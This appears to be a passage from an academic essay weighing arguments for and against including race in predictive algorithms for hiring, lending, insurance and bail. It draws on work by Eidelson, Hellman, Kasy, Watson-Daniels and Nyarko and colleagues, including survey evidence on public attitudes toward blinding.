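### Making race official

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, describes how using a visible trait to predict a hidden one can keep an inequality going. Suppose a skill takes a year to learn and employers can observe it only imperfectly. Fewer minority applicants have it, so employers give less weight to evidence that a minority applicant has it. Learning the skill might then raise a majority applicant's chance of a job by 40 percentage points and a minority applicant's by only 10. Fewer minority applicants will think the year worthwhile, so the employers' expectation comes true. Every employer may be reasoning correctly from good data. Eidelson therefore values bans on using race in hiring even where race is predictive.

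Eidelson thinks stigma makes the cycle worse because the public accepts a stigmatized group's troubles as normal, and he contrasts the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones. A formula that includes race may also lend official authority to a doubtful idea, as the kidney equation did for years with a belief about Black people's muscles.

The usual reply is that ignoring race does not stop it from mattering and can hide the harm. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, takes up the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva's account of how people justify racial inequality without appearing racist. They may appeal to equal opportunity while leaving out who has lacked it, or explain segregation as a natural preference for living among similar people. They may also blame a group's culture, or concede that racism exists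 but deny that it still affects people's lives much. Watson-Daniels warns researchers against equating neutrality about race with scientific objectivity. The diabetes score that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built without race looks neutral, but it misses Asian patients who need screening, and a hospital that kept no racial data could not discover this.

The reply is a better argument for auditing by race than for using race to predict. A hospital can find the missed patients in an audit and then decide what to do about them. Race-aware models can also make inequality look natural. A loan officer who sees that the model rates Black applicants as riskier may take this for a fact about Black people.

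The strength of the objection seems to depend on whether including race improves or worsens the disadvantaged group's scores. In the example of the biased managers, including sex raises women's predicted sales, so their good work is rewarded more and Eidelson's cycle weakens. On the loan platform, including race would have worsened the terms for Black borrowers, which could strengthen the cycle.

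### Passing past injustice on to its victims

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that an accurate prediction can still lead to a wrong. In her example, a woman named Amy has suffered domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but it charges her more because she was abused, which adds a financial harm to the physical one.

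Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if they treat it or its immediate effects as a reason for acting, and their action worsens the resulting harm. As Eidelson explains Hellman's view, an entrepreneur who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery adds to the robbery's harm, but compounds the injustice only if the competitor's weakness was a reason for opening.

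Hellman's concern applies to accurate data as well as biased data. Better measurement can correct an unfair performance review, but it does not help people whose pay really is lower because of discrimination.

The difference matters for race-aware models. In the example of the biased teachers, including race protects the group that the bias harms. But if past discrimination has made a group less likely to repay loans, including race lets the lender charge more precisely for the effects of that discrimination. On the loan platform, including race would have cost the average Black borrower about $80 more a year on a balance of $10,000. Nobody has shown how much of the difference in default rates comes from past injustice. Hellman answers that a decision-maker must rely on the best evidence available, and that the reason against acting is stronger when injustice is more likely to be the cause.

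A model that omits race can still compound past injustice. If women repay loans less often because employers have underpaid them, a lender who uses sex to predict repayment compounds that injustice, and so does a lender who uses only income. Hellman still thinks the law has grounds to treat the lender who uses sex more strictly, because openly classifying people by race or sex is more likely to demean them.

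Refusing to compound an injustice also costs money. If 20 of an insurer's 1,000 customers are abuse victims and each costs $300 a year more than average, charging them the normal price costs the insurer $6,000 a year, or $6 per customer. If only one insurer spreads this cost across its customers, it may lose some of them to cheaper rivals, so Hellman suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers. By 2015, 42 US states had passed some protection of this kind for abuse victims. In hiring and lending, Hellman expects the principle to matter mainly for applicants who fall just short of the standard.

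Eidelson doubts that compounding past injustice is a separate wrong. An employer might rely on a generalization about Black candidates to turn down a wealthy, recent African immigrant who has suffered little racial injustice. The decision would not compound a past wrong against this person, yet it seems objectionable for much the same reason as rejecting other Black candidates on that basis. Eidelson would focus instead on a decision's future effects. When a society's advantages follow racial lines, that pattern damages people's opportunities and relationships however it arose, and accurate selection tends to reproduce it. On this view, a bank's duty depends on the effects of its loans. If relaxing its lending criteria would lead many new Black borrowers into foreclosure, the bank may do better to leave the criteria unchanged.

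Neither argument requires a less accurate prediction. Eidelson even cites the 2018 paper's advice to keep the best prediction and change the cutoff. A lender that followed this advice could learn that a group's risk is higher and still choose not to pass on the full cost. But US lenders are generally not allowed to set separate cutoffs by race. With a single cutoff, a higher risk score leads directly to a refusal or a higher price. Hellman's objection is strongest in that case, unless the refused loans would mostly have harmed the borrowers.

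Better prediction can also reduce the total burden to be shared out. In their 2019 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in New York, which found that an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine-tenths of those in jail, so they would have gained most. However, the study compared an algorithm with judges, so it supports using better predictions in general, not including race in particular.

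### Whose aim accuracy serves

*Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to profits. The company passes over two Black employees after the algorithm predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximizes profits as intended. In a second case, a university lowers its cutoff for minority applicants, and an auditor calls this biased because the university treated applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

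Kasy objects that common definitions of fairness support both verdicts. Under these definitions, unequal treatment is fair if differences in merit explain it, and merit means whatever contributes to the decision-maker's goal. The definitions therefore protect the company's interest in profit more than the interests of the people it passes over.

Kasy proposes judging a decision by its effect on people's welfare. Suppose a training programme has one place left. With the place, Ann would earn $50,000 a year instead of $45,000, and Ben would earn $35,000 instead of $20,000. Choosing the person who would earn the most after training would give Ann the place, even though Ben would gain three times as much from it. Kasy's measure would favour Ben because of his larger gain, and usually also because it gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Because the measure is based on the welfare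 of individuals, it would reflect growing inequality within a racial group as well as between groups.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the 2018 argument, which never equated fairness with accuracy and allows the decision-maker to value a diverse class for its own sake. But in the later welfare model, a place matters only for the success it produces, even if successes in the disadvantaged group count for more. The benefit to the applicant's own life is not counted separately. Rambachan and colleagues could answer by making that benefit the outcome of interest. They would then have another reason to include race, since it may help predict who benefits. Kasy's own formulas use all the available information about a person, including group membership. The objection therefore changes what a model should predict but gives no reason to exclude race.

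Kasy's measure is harder to apply than a prediction of default because it requires evidence of how similar people fare with and without the loan or place. If a lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 15%, it has no records of how such people do with a loan. Kasy notes that the method fails under fixed rules like this one.

Kasy also proves that several standard measures of unfairness shrink towards zero as a firm's profits approach the maximum it could earn if it knew in advance how each applicant would turn out. A firm near that maximum makes almost no errors about anyone, so its error rates must be nearly equal across groups. This result resembles the exception for perfect prediction in the 2016 theorem. The loan models described earlier are far less accurate, so the result has little relevance to lenders of this kind.

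Another question is who chooses the algorithm's objective. In earlier work, as Watson-Daniels describes it, Kasy and Rediet Abebe urge researchers to challenge the assumptions behind that objective. The disclosure rules that Kleinberg and colleagues propose would partly address this by letting outsiders question a firm's choice of outcome. But disclosure doesn't give borrowers the power to change a lender's objective, so a bank can build an accurate race-aware model, disclose everything and continue to maximize profits.

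Watson-Daniels is wary of the whole debate about whether using race is fair. Researchers who start by asking whether a healthcare algorithm harms Black patients may end up asking whether a race-aware one is unfair to white patients. This shift can be a diversion, but it isn't always one, because on the loan platform Black applicants themselves had the most to lose from the race-aware model.

### Fair process apart from results

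Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, trace a long-running division in American law between two ideas of discrimination. The first concerns process and forbids classifying people by race, while the second concerns outcomes and forbids practices that worsen a disadvantaged group's position. Segregated schools violated both. The two ideas conflict when a university gives applicants from under-represented minorities 20 extra points out of 100, which the first forbids and the second may allow.

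People who care about process can accept that blinding has drawbacks. Many people think courts should exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, even when the evidence is true and excluding it lets a guilty person go free. A rule that officials never sort people by race might likewise be worth keeping despite its drawbacks. The rule also guards against officials whose motives nobody can check. Nyarko and colleagues, who are sceptical of blinding, accept that abandoning it could make deliberate discrimination easier to hide. They suggest keeping blinding as the default and demanding strong evidence from anyone who wants an exception.

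But the rule can do great harm, including to the people it is meant to protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes colleges where a formal rule lowers both diversity and academic success. Anyone who insists on the rule must justify it to the minority applicants who lost places because of it.

Objectors may also have different processes in mind. Pope and Sydnor's averaging method should satisfy those who want applicants treated equally, but not those who want officials never to handle racial data.

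If classifying people by race wrongs them, they may be able to consent to it. A hospital could ask patients whether they want their race included in a diabetes risk score, and one patient's choice would not harm another. Consent works badly for college places or jobs, because an applicant who gains from disclosing race may displace someone who never agreed to a comparison that uses it.

### What people accept once they know the effects

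Nyarko and colleagues tested whether Americans regard blinding as a matter of principle. In July 2020 they surveyed 1,009 people, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, about tools that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Half chose between a blind tool and one that uses race, and the other half chose between a blind tool and one that uses gender.

One group of 126 people got no further information. Of those asked about race, 90% preferred the blind tool, 76% strongly. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred it. Many gave moral reasons, such as that racial profiling is wrong. Only about 60 people answered each question, so the margins of error are roughly 7 points for race and 12 for gender.

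Another 120 people first read a short argument attributed to experts. The version about race argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black man than in a white man, and a tool that ignores race overestimates Black defendants' risk. Average support for using race or gender rose to about neutral. The researchers found shifts of similar size among 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers.

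Another 613 people saw release rates instead of an argument. The blind tool released half of each group, while the tool that used race or gender released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, or of women, depending on the version. Support for using race or gender rose with the share released. People who learned that the race-aware tool would release fewer Black defendants answered almost exactly like those given no information, which suggests that most people assume race will count against Black defendants.

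Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people support blinding because they expect it to help disadvantaged groups. The researchers had respondents choose between two reasons for blinding, one about outcomes and one about process. A quarter of those given no information chose the reason about outcomes, and even people who chose the one about process became more open to using race.

Another explanation, which fits some of the results better, is that people may be more willing to use race to correct an error than to help a group. Support for using race was lower in every numerical version than after the expert argument, even when the tool released 70% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones. Almost nobody who favoured the race-aware tool after reading the argument mentioned higher release rates, but many said it would predict better. In an earlier survey of 100 online workers, which Nyarko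 and colleagues cite, 21% thought it fair to use race in such a tool, and 42% did if it made predictions more accurate. The expert argument was also one-sided and included the claim that the blind tool was discriminatory, so the experiment partly measures how persuasive a short passage can be.

Two later experiments support this distinction. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 598 Americans about hiring and 595 about bail. Some read about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalized people over others with similar qualifications or criminal records. Others read about one that favoured privileged people, one that treated everyone alike, or one whose effects were not described.

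Respondents rated equal treatment above favouring either marginalized or privileged groups. In hiring, they preferred an algorithm that favoured marginalized groups to one that favoured privileged groups, and liberals trusted and supported the former more than conservatives did. In bail decisions, they rated the two about equally badly on average, though non-white respondents rated the algorithm that favoured marginalized groups higher than white respondents did. Telling people about past and continuing injustice made no measurable difference. An algorithm that favours one group among similar people is more like a separate cutoff than a race-aware prediction. Americans may therefore resist the 2018 advice to set separate cutoffs more than the advice to include race in the prediction, though the two studies differ too much to compare their numbers directly.

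Surveys like these can show that a supposedly universal taboo is not universal, or that a policy may reduce public trust in a hospital or court, but they can't show whether the policy is right. A defendant's objection to racial classification is not resolved because most people would accept it, nor is harm to a patient from a score that omits race justified because most people like blinding. Responses also depend on the facts given in the question. Respondents became more open to using race after reading that it would help Black defendants, which is little evidence that they would accept it in a loan model that would hurt Black borrowers.

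Nyarko and colleagues suggest building both models and using the race-aware one only if it benefits the protected group. On the loan platform, this rule would probably exclude race and include gender. Many of their respondents would be pleased, but the lender would be correcting its errors about women while knowingly keeping its errors about Black borrowers. Hellman's principle offers a reason to accept this difference, but someone who thinks fairness requires the same process for everybody would reject it.
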